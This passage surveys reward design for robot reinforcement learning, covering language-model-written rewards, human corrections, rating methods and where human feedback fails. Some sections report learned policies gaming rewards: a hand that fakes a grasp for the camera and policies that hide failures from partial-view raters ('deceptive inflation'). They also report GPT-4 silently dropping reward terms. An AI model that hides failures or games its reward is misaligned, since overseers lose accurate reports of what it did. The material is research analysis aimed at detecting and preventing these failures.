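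Other recent methods are designed to learn more from each intervention. Operators usually take over because they dislike what the robot is doing. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) treats interventions as preferences and uses them to adjust how much credit the poor stretches of an eventually successful attempt receive. *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* (2026) uses occasional interventions to update both the reward and the policy. On six real tasks, it needed 28.0% less human effort than the methods it was compared with, and its performance dropped 47.6% less than theirs when conditions changed after training.

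## Can people correct a written reward by saying what went wrong?

The method of Christiano and colleagues uses people's comparisons to train a neural network as the reward, but Eureka and similar systems keep the reward as code. A person who dislikes what the trained robot does can describe the problem in a sentence, and a language model rewrites the reward code. This takes less effort than making hundreds of comparisons, and anyone who reads code can see what changed. But the language model still has to turn the sentence into a formula, which may not match the request.

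### Five versions of a running reward

Ma and colleagues tested this kind of correction on a simulated humanoid whose stated goal was to run as fast as possible. GPT-4 wrote one reward function per round instead of the 16 in Eureka's usual search, and a person's comment replaced the automatic training statistics. The researchers kept the comments colloquial so that people without expertise could give them.

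GPT-4's first reward function rewarded forward speed and penalised effort, joints at their limits and falling. The humanoid learned to move in what the person called a "forward squat jump", and the person asked for something more like running. GPT-4 then added a reward for an upright torso, a reward it labelled as alternating leg movements, and a penalty it labelled as both feet leaving the ground.

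The next policy did alternate its legs, but it kept its torso very low, in what the person called a duck walk. The person asked for upright running, and GPT-4 doubled the reward for an upright torso, set the reward to −1 whenever the torso's height fell below 1, and added a reward for height. The humanoid then hopped forward on one foot. The person described the hopping and asked again for upright running. GPT-4 added a penalty for using the legs unequally and set the reward to −1 whenever the body rotated quickly. It also removed both torso-height terms without mentioning it.

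The person noticed that the penalty for a low torso was gone and asked GPT-4 to "just add it back in". GPT-4 restored the penalty but never restored the reward for height.

| Term in the reward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward speed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties for effort, joint limits and falling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Alternating leg movements" | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
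| Penalty for "both feet off the ground" | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upright torso | – | Yes | Doubled | Doubled | Doubled |
| Penalty for a low torso | – | – | Yes | – | Yes |
| Torso height | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| Penalty for unequal use of the legs | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty for fast rotation | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |

GPT-4 rewrote the whole program each time, so a fix for one complaint could undo the fix for another. When asked to restore the penalty, it used the same threshold and mentioned the duck walk again, so it evidently still had the earlier messages. That request, unlike the other comments, was about the code rather than the robot's behaviour. Someone who watched only the videos couldn't have made it, and would have had to wait for another policy to train to find out whether the duck walk had come back.

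The restored penalty was also stricter. In the third version, the program added the reward for height after applying the penalty, so a torso at a height of 0.9 earned −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, compared with −1 in the fifth version.

### A label that doesn't match the formula

The term for alternating leg movements is

leg reward = | j₁ − j₂ |

Here j₁ and j₂ are the positions of two joints at the same instant, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The formula uses nothing from earlier instants, so it can't measure whether the legs take turns, and it favours a frozen pose over alternation. A humanoid that freezes with the joints at 0.9 and −0.9 earns 1.8 at every step. If it swings the joints smoothly between those two positions, always in opposite directions, the reward averages only about 1.15 because the difference between j₁ and j₂ passes through zero twice in each cycle.

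The two joints may not be in the legs. GPT-4 used the first two of the humanoid's 21 joint positions, but the simulator code in its prompt doesn't name the joints. Ma and colleagues also tested a humanoid in a second simulator, MuJoCo. Its documentation names the joints, and the first ones bend the waist. If both humanoids list their joints in the same order, the term rewarded twisting or bending at the waist.

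The jumping penalty has a similar fault. It counts how many of two force readings are exactly zero, but these measure forces at the same two joints, not contact between the feet and the ground. The later penalty for unequal use of the legs is |j₁ + j₂ − 1|, where j₁ and j₂ are the two joint positions. A humanoid can avoid it by holding any pose in which they add up to 1.

The second policy alternated its legs anyway, probably because the reward included speed and this is a fast way to travel on two legs. A person watching the video had good reason to think the new term worked. But the third version kept the same term, and the humanoid hopped on one foot.

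Rewarding the two hips for moving in opposite directions would have been closer to the request. The robot would get no reward for holding still, and it would have to swing each leg back at the end of its range. The simulator code supplies the speed of every joint, so GPT-4 could have written this reward if it had identified the right joints.

### Slower but preferred

Ma and colleagues showed two videos in random order to 20 students who had no part in the research. One showed a humanoid trained with the person's corrections, and the other showed one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. Fifteen students preferred the corrected runner and five preferred the other. The corrected runner was 26% slower, with a forward speed of 5.58 compared with 7.53.

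The instruction was to run as fast as possible, and the fitness score measured distance covered, so the corrected runner did worse on both. Most of the students evidently cared about something that neither the instruction nor the score included. Ma and colleagues describe the corrected gait as safer and more stable.

If the students had chosen at random, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5, in either direction, would have happened about 4% of the time. But all 20 judged the same pair of videos, made with two particular policies, so the result applies only to those two policies. It also doesn't show whether people would prefer the corrected gait to an uncorrected one at the same speed.

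People can also help by writing the first draft of a reward. Ma and colleagues started Eureka's automatic search from experts' rewards on several tasks for two robot hands. On every task, the resulting reward did better than both the expert's reward and the one Eureka found by itself. In a task where one hand passes an object to the other, the success rate rose from 33% with the expert's reward to 64%. The researchers suggest that people generally know which quantities matter for a task but are worse at combining them into a reward.

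### Missing preferences and missing steps

Text2Reward collects a comment from a person after each round of training. Xie and colleagues write that a comment might help when the instruction omits a preference, such as using a cabinet's handle, or when the task is too hard to learn as stated. If a robot fails to "clean up the desk", for example, a person could explain that it should pick up the items and put them in the drawer.

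The researchers told Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, to lie down, but didn't say which way up. After watching the result, a person commented that "the Ant's torso should be top down, not bottom up". GPT-4 rewrote the reward, and under the next policy Ant lay the way the person wanted. In a separate test of first-draft rewards, the researchers judged that Ant had lain down successfully in 98 of 100 attempts, so a policy can follow the instruction almost every time and still need correcting.

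The harder case was stacking one cube on another, where the arm has to reach, grasp, place and release the cube and leave it still. Xie and colleagues began with six rewards that GPT-4 had drafted, three with an expert's reward for a similar task as an example and three without one. Whoever gave the feedback saw only a video and a graph of the success rate during training, not the code. For the drafts written with an example, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly one and made training faster. The other drafts were worse, and the same amount of feedback improved them less.

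A comment such as "the arm never lets go" helps most when the reward program already has a sensible structure and needs only one more term. The better drafts usually used conditions to separate the stages of a task, while the poorer ones added all the terms together. Xie and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 could write the stages first and then fill in the details interactively.

In the cube experiment, the researchers gave the comments themselves, and they knew what makes a reward work even if they couldn't see the code, so the result may not hold for ordinary users. They also didn't test how much GPT-4 improved its program when it revised without a comment, so some of the improvement may have come from trying again.

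Each comment in Text2Reward also requires training another policy, which took between half an hour and ten hours for tasks in the same set of simulations. Language to Rewards uses a planner instead of training, so a person can correct the motion over several turns without this delay. A follow-up instruction can change one term of the reward without changing the rest. One group of the paper's test tasks includes instructions that modify an existing skill, such as having a four-legged robot turn in place with some of its feet lifted. These corrections still have to fit the system's fixed template.

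### Selecting rewards by comparison

In all these experiments, the newest version of the reward replaced the previous one, whether or not it was better. Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024), in *REvolve*, used people's judgments to decide which versions to keep. Their method treats reward functions as a population that evolves:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, and a learning algorithm trains a policy on each.
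2. People watch pairs of videos, each 30 to 40 seconds long, and choose the better policy or call a tie. They also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work.
3. An Elo system, the rating method used in chess, converts these choices into a fitness score for each reward function.
4. The program keeps a new reward function only if it scores at least as well as the average of the group it joins.
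5. GPT-4 writes the next 16, either by changing one term of a successful reward function or by combining the best terms of two. Its prompt includes the ticked comments.

The program keeps 13 such groups and sometimes moves a reward function from one to another. Unlike Eureka, it can therefore keep a promising idea that isn't yet the best.

Hazra and colleagues ran seven rounds on each of three simulated tasks: driving a car, running with a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. They compared REvolve with a version of Eureka that also used people's choices and comments. Both methods also had automatic versions, which replaced the people with a hand-written fitness formula and training statistics. Evaluators who hadn't helped with training then compared the best policies, which all started with a rating of 1,500.

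| Policy | Driving | Humanoid | Opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback raised the rating in all six comparisons, three for each method. This is partly to be expected, since people chose the rewards and people judged the results. The versions with human feedback also scored higher on the hand-written fitness formulas, which is stronger evidence because the automatic versions had used those formulas to select their rewards. For the humanoid and the hand, the researchers suggest that the automatic feedback contained too little information to guide revision.

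The gaps between ratings reflect modest preferences. On the usual chess scale, REvolve's 76-point lead over Eureka in driving means that people would prefer its policy about 61% of the time, and its 29-point lead for the humanoid corresponds to about 54%. The researchers also ran each search with only two random seeds.

Hazra and colleagues then used the best driving rewards to train new policies in unfamiliar surroundings. In a setting with heavier traffic, the car trained on REvolve's reward lasted an average of 135 out of 1,000 possible steps, compared with 99 for Eureka's and 71 for the expert's. A human driver completed all 1,000. On the hand-written formula, REvolve's car still scored 0.68 and the human 0.75, so the scores showed little of the difference. The researchers think the policy's vision system sometimes failed to detect oncoming cars, which a better reward wouldn't fix.

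REvolve requires a lot of work from its evaluators. In each round, ten people each judged 20 pairs, for a total of nearly four hours of video. Training the 16 driving policies for a round took about 50 hours on 16 high-end processors, so two days passed between sets of comments. In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues use a similar loop, adding people's feedback on videos to a language model's prompt along with a request for better rewards. They aim to reduce the number of human judgments needed, and they tested the method partly with simulated preferences instead of real ones.

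### Checking a reward before training

Most of the waiting comes from having to train a policy before anyone can judge the reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a check that needs no training. A person ranks a set of existing rollouts from best to worst, and a program ranks the same rollouts by the total reward that each would earn. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient measures how far the two rankings agree:

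σ = (P − Q) ÷ √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

P is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X counts pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y counts those tied only in the person's. The result is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete reversal.

In their example, a self-driving car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of a safe trip and a 10% chance of a crash, so it earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average. The reward therefore ranks the gamble above staying parked, while most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on five of the six possible pairs and disagree on one, so σ = (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

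A designer who saw this score could try a larger penalty for crashing:

| Reward for a crash | Average reward for the gamble | σ |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 1 |

At −90, the gamble and the parked car tie, which costs less than an outright disagreement.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient if the rollouts in each comparison start from the same distribution of states. Designers can then add hints of this kind without affecting the score. But the coefficient covers only the behaviour in the ranked rollouts, so a reward could score 1 on a set of ordinary drives and still favour an exploit that none of them contains. The researchers recommend including very different kinds of behaviour, for example by using rollouts from policies partly trained on different rewards. In the grid world where Booth and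 colleagues' participants had tried to keep an agent fed, scores from 12 well-chosen rollouts closely matched those from 1,200.

### Two studies with practitioners

The 2025 paper tested the coefficient with 11 people who use reinforcement learning. In each round, they saw two reward functions for this grid world and had to pick the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 rollouts. Many of the reward functions came from Booth and colleagues' study. Each person did the task with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

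When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better policies about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding the plot raised it to 95%. Muslimani and colleagues report a relative improvement of 41%, or about 28 percentage points. Participants also rated the work as less demanding with this help. Without it, three of the 11 made no mistakes and six did no better than chance.

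The test conditions were favourable because the "expert" ranking came from the same measure that later determined which reward was better. The coefficient therefore gave participants fairly direct information about the right answer. A real expert's ranking would contain errors, and the results also left out the time needed to produce a ranking.

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave another 11 practitioners a harder task, which was to choose eight weights for a reward in Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft should touch down between two flags. One of the researchers acted as the expert and judged 148 pairs of videos, and participants watched 15 of them. All participants could see how much reward each rollout would earn as they changed the weights, and six also saw the coefficient.

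Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 20% of attempts for the group without the coefficient and 63% for the group with it. That second group also reported a workload about 30% lower. The groups were very small, and results varied widely within them. The figures for the five people without the coefficient match one complete success and four complete failures. The difference only narrowly passed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.042).

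Both groups could see which rollout in each pair earned more reward, so the coefficient added little new information. It probably helped by combining many comparisons into one number that people could try to raise. They still had to adjust the weights by hand, and did so 44 times on average, compared with 50 without the coefficient.

That effort led Muslimani and colleagues to automate the search. A score based on counting agreements changes in jumps, which training can't follow smoothly, so they replaced each count with a smooth curve that depends on the difference in reward between the two rollouts. A program can then adjust the reward to raise the score directly. One mistaken judgment has a limited effect because the curve levels off, whereas the penalty in the standard method keeps growing as the model becomes more confident in the opposite answer. On Lunar Lander and two simulated robot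 tasks, this method matched or beat the standard one. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, it produced driving styles that better reflected different preferences.

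## Where does human feedback itself fail?

In 2017, OpenAI used people's comparisons of short video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. The hand instead learned to stay between the camera and the object without touching it. On screen, it covered the object much as a grasping hand would, so it appeared to be holding it.

A single camera doesn't record depth, so a hand in front of an object and a hand around it can produce almost the same picture. When raters preferred clips in which the hand seemed to hold the object, the reward model learned to reward that picture, and training led the policy to produce it more often. The policy only had to repeat what earned reward and didn't need any information about the raters.

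OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth, and reports that this dealt with the problem, but gives no figures. Krakovna and colleagues cite the hand as an example of inaccurate feedback, which they distinguish from a reward model that generalises poorly. They write that more feedback can correct a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. But more comparisons of the hand from the same camera would probably have repeated the mistake.

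### Raters who see only part of what happens

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem in general. The usual method assumes that a person knows everything that happened in two rollouts and tends to prefer the one with more total reward. In the paper's version, the person sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares the total rewards they expect. The learning algorithm still treats the person's answers as if they had seen everything.

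Their main example is a software assistant that can suppress error messages while it installs a program. A robot could hide a failure in the same way. Suppose an arm has to take a glass out of a closed box and put it on a shelf, and half of its attempts break the glass. When the glass breaks, the arm can leave the pieces on the table or drop them back in the box and close the lid. A glass on the shelf is worth 6 points to the owner. Pieces on the table are worth −4, and pieces in the box −5, because nobody knows to clear them up. Never opening the box is worth 0.

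A rater who sees a closed box and an empty shelf can't tell whether the arm hid a broken glass or never attempted the task. If a broken glass is worth −5 and no attempt is worth 0, a rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of hidden pieces will see the scene as worth about 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.5.

| Policy | True average value | Average value to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Leave any pieces on the table | 1 | 1 |
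| Hide any pieces in the box | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Never open the box | 0 | −0.5 |

The reward model learns the rater's values, so training favours hiding the pieces. If the rater thought the chance of hidden pieces was above 80%, hiding them would look worse than leaving them on the table. Lang and colleagues calculated a similar threshold for the software assistant, and in their experiments the trained policy switched behaviour exactly where they had predicted.

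Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when a policy scores better by making people overestimate it. The opposite failure, overjustification, is when a policy gives up true value so that people don't underestimate it. For example, a robot arm might hold every glass up to the camera for a minute before shelving it. Lang and colleagues proved that if raters' partial views lead training to a policy that isn't truly the best, and their judgments don't also favour the best one, the trained policy must show at least one of these failures. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same view.

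They also worked out how much an algorithm could recover if it knew exactly what the rater believed. When people see everything, unlimited comparisons determine the value of every rollout up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy. With partial views, that may no longer be true. In the glass example, the comparisons show only that the closed box seems to be worth −0.5. Values of −5 for hidden pieces and 0 for not trying give that figure, but so do values of +4 and −1:

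0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.5

Collecting more comparisons would not show which of these two possibilities is true, and if the second is true, the best policy is to hide the pieces. In other tasks, the comparisons determine all the values up to a constant, so this ambiguity doesn't arise. Lang and colleagues proved that in those tasks, a small error in the algorithm's model of the rater's beliefs causes only a small error in the learned values.

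Lang and colleagues tried this in four small experiments with a simulated rater. The standard method never found the best policy. The method that allowed for the rater's limited view found it in three of the four, although they attributed one of these successes to luck because some ambiguity remained. This method also had the simulated rater's exact beliefs, which nobody could supply for a real person. A more practical option, which they mention but didn't test, is to combine many easy partial views with a few harder full inspections, such as opening the box.

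### Features that accompany good behaviour

Accurate feedback from a rater who sees everything can still produce a bad reward. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated robot tasks, giving each model 52,326 comparisons made by a program that knew the true reward. They then trained one set of policies on the learned rewards and another on the true ones.

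| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The policies earned a lot of the learned reward, so the learning algorithm didn't cause the failure. In the feeding task, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 277 under that reward, while the much more successful policy scored only 124.

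The feeding robot has to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Let y be the spoon's position relative to the mouth in centimetres, negative in front of the face. The distance part of the true reward is −|y|. Nearly all the rollouts in the comparisons kept the spoon in front of the face, where −|y| and y are equal, and the reward model learned something closer to y. Five centimetres behind the mouth, −|y| is −5 but y is +5. The policy moved the spoon towards the back of the head and even past it.

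The reaching arm exploited a weaker correlation. Its joint speed wasn't part of the true reward, but speeds in the training data were slightly higher when the reward was high. The reward model therefore learned to reward speed slightly, and the arm folded itself up and spun fast enough to make that reward large. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of error reward confusion.

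A reward model's accuracy on new pairs was a poor predictor of how well the resulting policy would perform. When Tien and colleagues added various kinds of noise to the comparisons, some reward models with 99.5% accuracy produced worse policies than others with 98.5%.

A designer can respond by choosing the reward model's inputs more carefully. Removing the inputs that played no part in the true reward greatly improved performance on the reaching task. This didn't help with feeding, because the misleading input was the spoon's position, which the model needed. Leaving out too much is also harmful. When the reward model had no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. For scratching, the most helpful change was adding an input that recorded whether the robot had just made a proper scratch, but someone has to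 write a program to detect one.

Other remedies did less well. Tien and colleagues tried a penalty for moving away from the training data, similar to the one Laidlaw and colleagues later used to keep policies close to a trusted one. Tien's penalty used a second neural network to estimate the distance, and the policy did even worse because it could exploit that network's errors too.

The researchers also tried repeated feedback. In each of 50 rounds, they took ten rollouts from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the earlier rollouts, and trained the reward model and the policy further. The reward model's error on test comparisons stayed very low, but the policy still performed badly. They call this experiment preliminary and don't establish why the new comparisons failed to correct the reward.

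### Small average errors and large losses

Luo and colleagues cite a result by Fluri and colleagues (2025) that a reward model with low prediction error can still lead to high regret after optimisation, even when people judge every clip correctly. Regret is the true reward that a policy loses compared with the best policy. It depends on the behaviour that training produces, which can differ from the behaviour in the data over which the prediction error is averaged.

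Suppose a robot arm is learning to stack blocks. In the data, 50% of attempts succeed, 49.9% fail harmlessly, and in 0.1% the arm throws the block. The true reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else. The reward model is correct except that it gives throwing a score of 2. Its average error is

ε = 0.001 × 2 = 0.002

and it ranks about 99.8% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. But throwing has the highest score, so a policy that maximises the learned reward always throws the block and never stacks it, for a regret of 1.

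The average error does put a limit on regret in this example. If the rarest kind of behaviour makes up a share d of the data, then

regret ≤ ε ÷ d

Here that gives 0.002 ÷ 0.001 = 2, which guarantees nothing, since regret can't exceed 1. To guarantee a regret of at most 0.1, the average error would have to be 20 times smaller. If throwing never appeared in the data, d would be 0 and there would be no guarantee.

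How much harm the error does also depends on how hard the policy optimises the reward. The formula that Luo and colleagues used for wrong-drawer failures multiplies each behaviour's share by e^(r/β), where r is its score and a larger 1/β means stronger optimisation:

| 1/β | Stacks the block | Fails harmlessly | Throws the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 87% | 12% | 1% |
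| 5 | 77% | 0.5% | 23% |
| 10 | 2% | Almost 0% | 98% |

Mild optimisation raises the success rate even though the reward model is wrong about throwing. As optimisation gets stronger, the success rate peaks and then collapses, while the reward model's average error on the original data stays at 0.002.

One response is to measure the reward model's error on the behaviour the policy produces. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) analyses reward models this way, weighting their errors according to the behaviour that optimisation favours. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) builds a similar correction into training by giving more weight to comparisons that resemble the current policy's behaviour. If throwing made up 0.1% of the data but 23% of the policy's attempts, each clip of throwing would count about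 230 times as much. The reward model would then fit those clips more closely, but the result would depend on a few judgments, and the correction can't help if the data contain no throwing.

### Judging a clip by where it leads

The standard formula for learning from comparisons assumes that people add up the reward within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people also consider how good the situation is at the start and end of the clip. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but stops before the crash. The second shows a car that was about to crash escaping with a scrape. The first car has lost no points yet, so the standard formula ranks the first clip higher, while most people would probably prefer the second.

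They propose that people choose the clip with less regret, which they define for a clip, in a task where each action has a fixed outcome, as

regret = V(start) − [total reward in the clip + V(end)]

V is the total reward that the best policy would earn from a given point onward. Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step and starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so under the standard formula the person is equally likely to choose either. The first clip ends three steps from the goal, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. The second ends seven steps away, so its regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Under the regret formula, the person therefore has a 98% chance of choosing the first clip.

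Knox and colleagues tested the regret and total reward formulas on 1,812 choices by 50 people, who compared clips of a delivery van moving around a grid. Regret gave the choice the person actually made a typical probability of about 57% (average loss 0.57), compared with 54% for total reward (0.62) and 50% for guessing (0.69). Regret described people's choices better than total reward did, but neither formula described them well.

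With small sets of comparisons, the regret formula led to nearly optimal policies more often than the standard formula. With the largest sets, both always did, so more data seems to make up for much of the mismatch, at least in this task. But the researchers had collected part of the data specifically to help the standard formula, which otherwise produced policies that did worse than a random one. The regret formula also relies on people recognising good decisions, which they are less likely to do when they don't know the task well.

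A further problem appears in tasks that end when the robot reaches its goal. If two clips have the same length, adding 2 points to every step raises both totals equally and doesn't change the predicted choice between them. The comparisons therefore fit a reward of −1 per step and a reward of +1 equally well. With −1, the best policy goes straight to the goal, but with +1 it avoids the goal to keep collecting points. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length attempts from their experiments, though their main reason was that the moment an attempt ended could reveal information about the task.

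*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that a learned reward can go badly wrong if it rewards a state for what it leads to. Its example has three states, which could describe an arm that stacks blocks. Suppose searching for a grip earns 0 points and succeeds one step in ten, holding a block above the stack loses 1 point a step, and releasing it earns 21 points and starts the search for the next block. The best policy averages 1.67 points a step. If the learned reward equals each state's long-term value, with searching set at 0, then holding is worth about 16.7 and releasing 19.3. Under this learned reward, stacking blocks averages only 3 points a step, while holding one forever earns 16.7, so the arm keeps holding the block and gets a true reward of −1 at every step.

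Researchers can also encourage people to follow the formula, rather than changing it to suit them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to do this with the delivery van. They showed people each clip's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed only the question. Showing the numbers and training people both brought choices closer to the intended formula. Changing the question had a significant effect in some cases.

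Showing people the numbers requires the true reward, so it isn't possible in practice. Training people is possible, but it also has limits. When people trained on the delivery van game later judged a different game, those who had learned to add up rewards still did so to some extent, while those who had learned to judge regret didn't. The researchers suspect fatigue, because the regret group reported more trouble focusing. Training people to add up rewards also made their choices fit that formula more closely, but the rewards learned from those choices performed comparatively poorly.

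### Which faults can more feedback repair?

Repeated feedback can correct only what a rater notices, and whether a rater notices rare behaviour depends partly on chance. The 700 comparisons that Christiano and colleagues used for a robot task contain 1,400 clips. If those clips were a random sample, behaviour that occurs in one clip in a thousand would have about a 75% chance of appearing at least once, and behaviour that occurs in one in ten thousand would have a 13% chance.

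If the policy exploits an error, the resulting behaviour becomes more common. Once the arm throws the block in 23% of attempts, ten random attempts have a 93% chance of including a throw, and a person who sees it can give it a low rating. This is the best argument for continuing to collect labels during training, and it explains why feedback throughout training helped in Pong. It doesn't apply to a failure that looks like success, such as the hand hovering in front of the camera, which raters would have rewarded more often as it became more common.

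Another round of human feedback is harder to run on a physical robot than in software. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage and $25 for computing. On a physical robot, each round also adds hours of wear, and the robot may break something before anyone can label the behaviour that caused the damage. More labels also don't remove disagreement between raters.

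Extra camera views and force readings can show raters what they would otherwise miss. A second camera at the side would have shown the gap between the hand and the object, and a force reading would have shown that the scratching robot was pushing too hard. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* recommends giving vision-language models information such as speed when success depends on it. Among the study's systems that didn't use the benchmark's score, the best one gave the judge data on the robot's state along with the images. It also included four other changes, so the effect of the added data alone is unclear. That test and OpenAI's white lines were both in simulation. Extra readings are safer to give to the rater than to the reward model, which may learn new coincidences from them, as it did with joint speed.

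Showing people the clips on which several reward models disagree can direct their attention to likely errors, although this sometimes backfired in Christiano and colleagues' simulations. It also misses errors that the models share. If every model had learned from clips with the spoon in front of the face, they might all give a higher score to a spoon behind the head.

Continued labelling has come closest to everyday use on physical robots. Its results in simulation are mixed, since labelling helped in Christiano and colleagues' experiments but didn't fix the policies in Tien and colleagues'. On real arms, SiLRI and the method in *Human-Guided Online Reward Adaptation for Real Robot Arm Manipulation* both used human feedback to update the reward during training, though the SiLRI experiments didn't isolate the effect of doing so. Luo and colleagues' check, which needs labels only before training,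 also gave a correct warning on recordings from a physical arm.

An operator beside a robot can look from another angle or check whether the gripper is really holding the object, which someone comparing recorded clips can't do. Results from operators in the laboratory may therefore not carry over to people who label video remotely.
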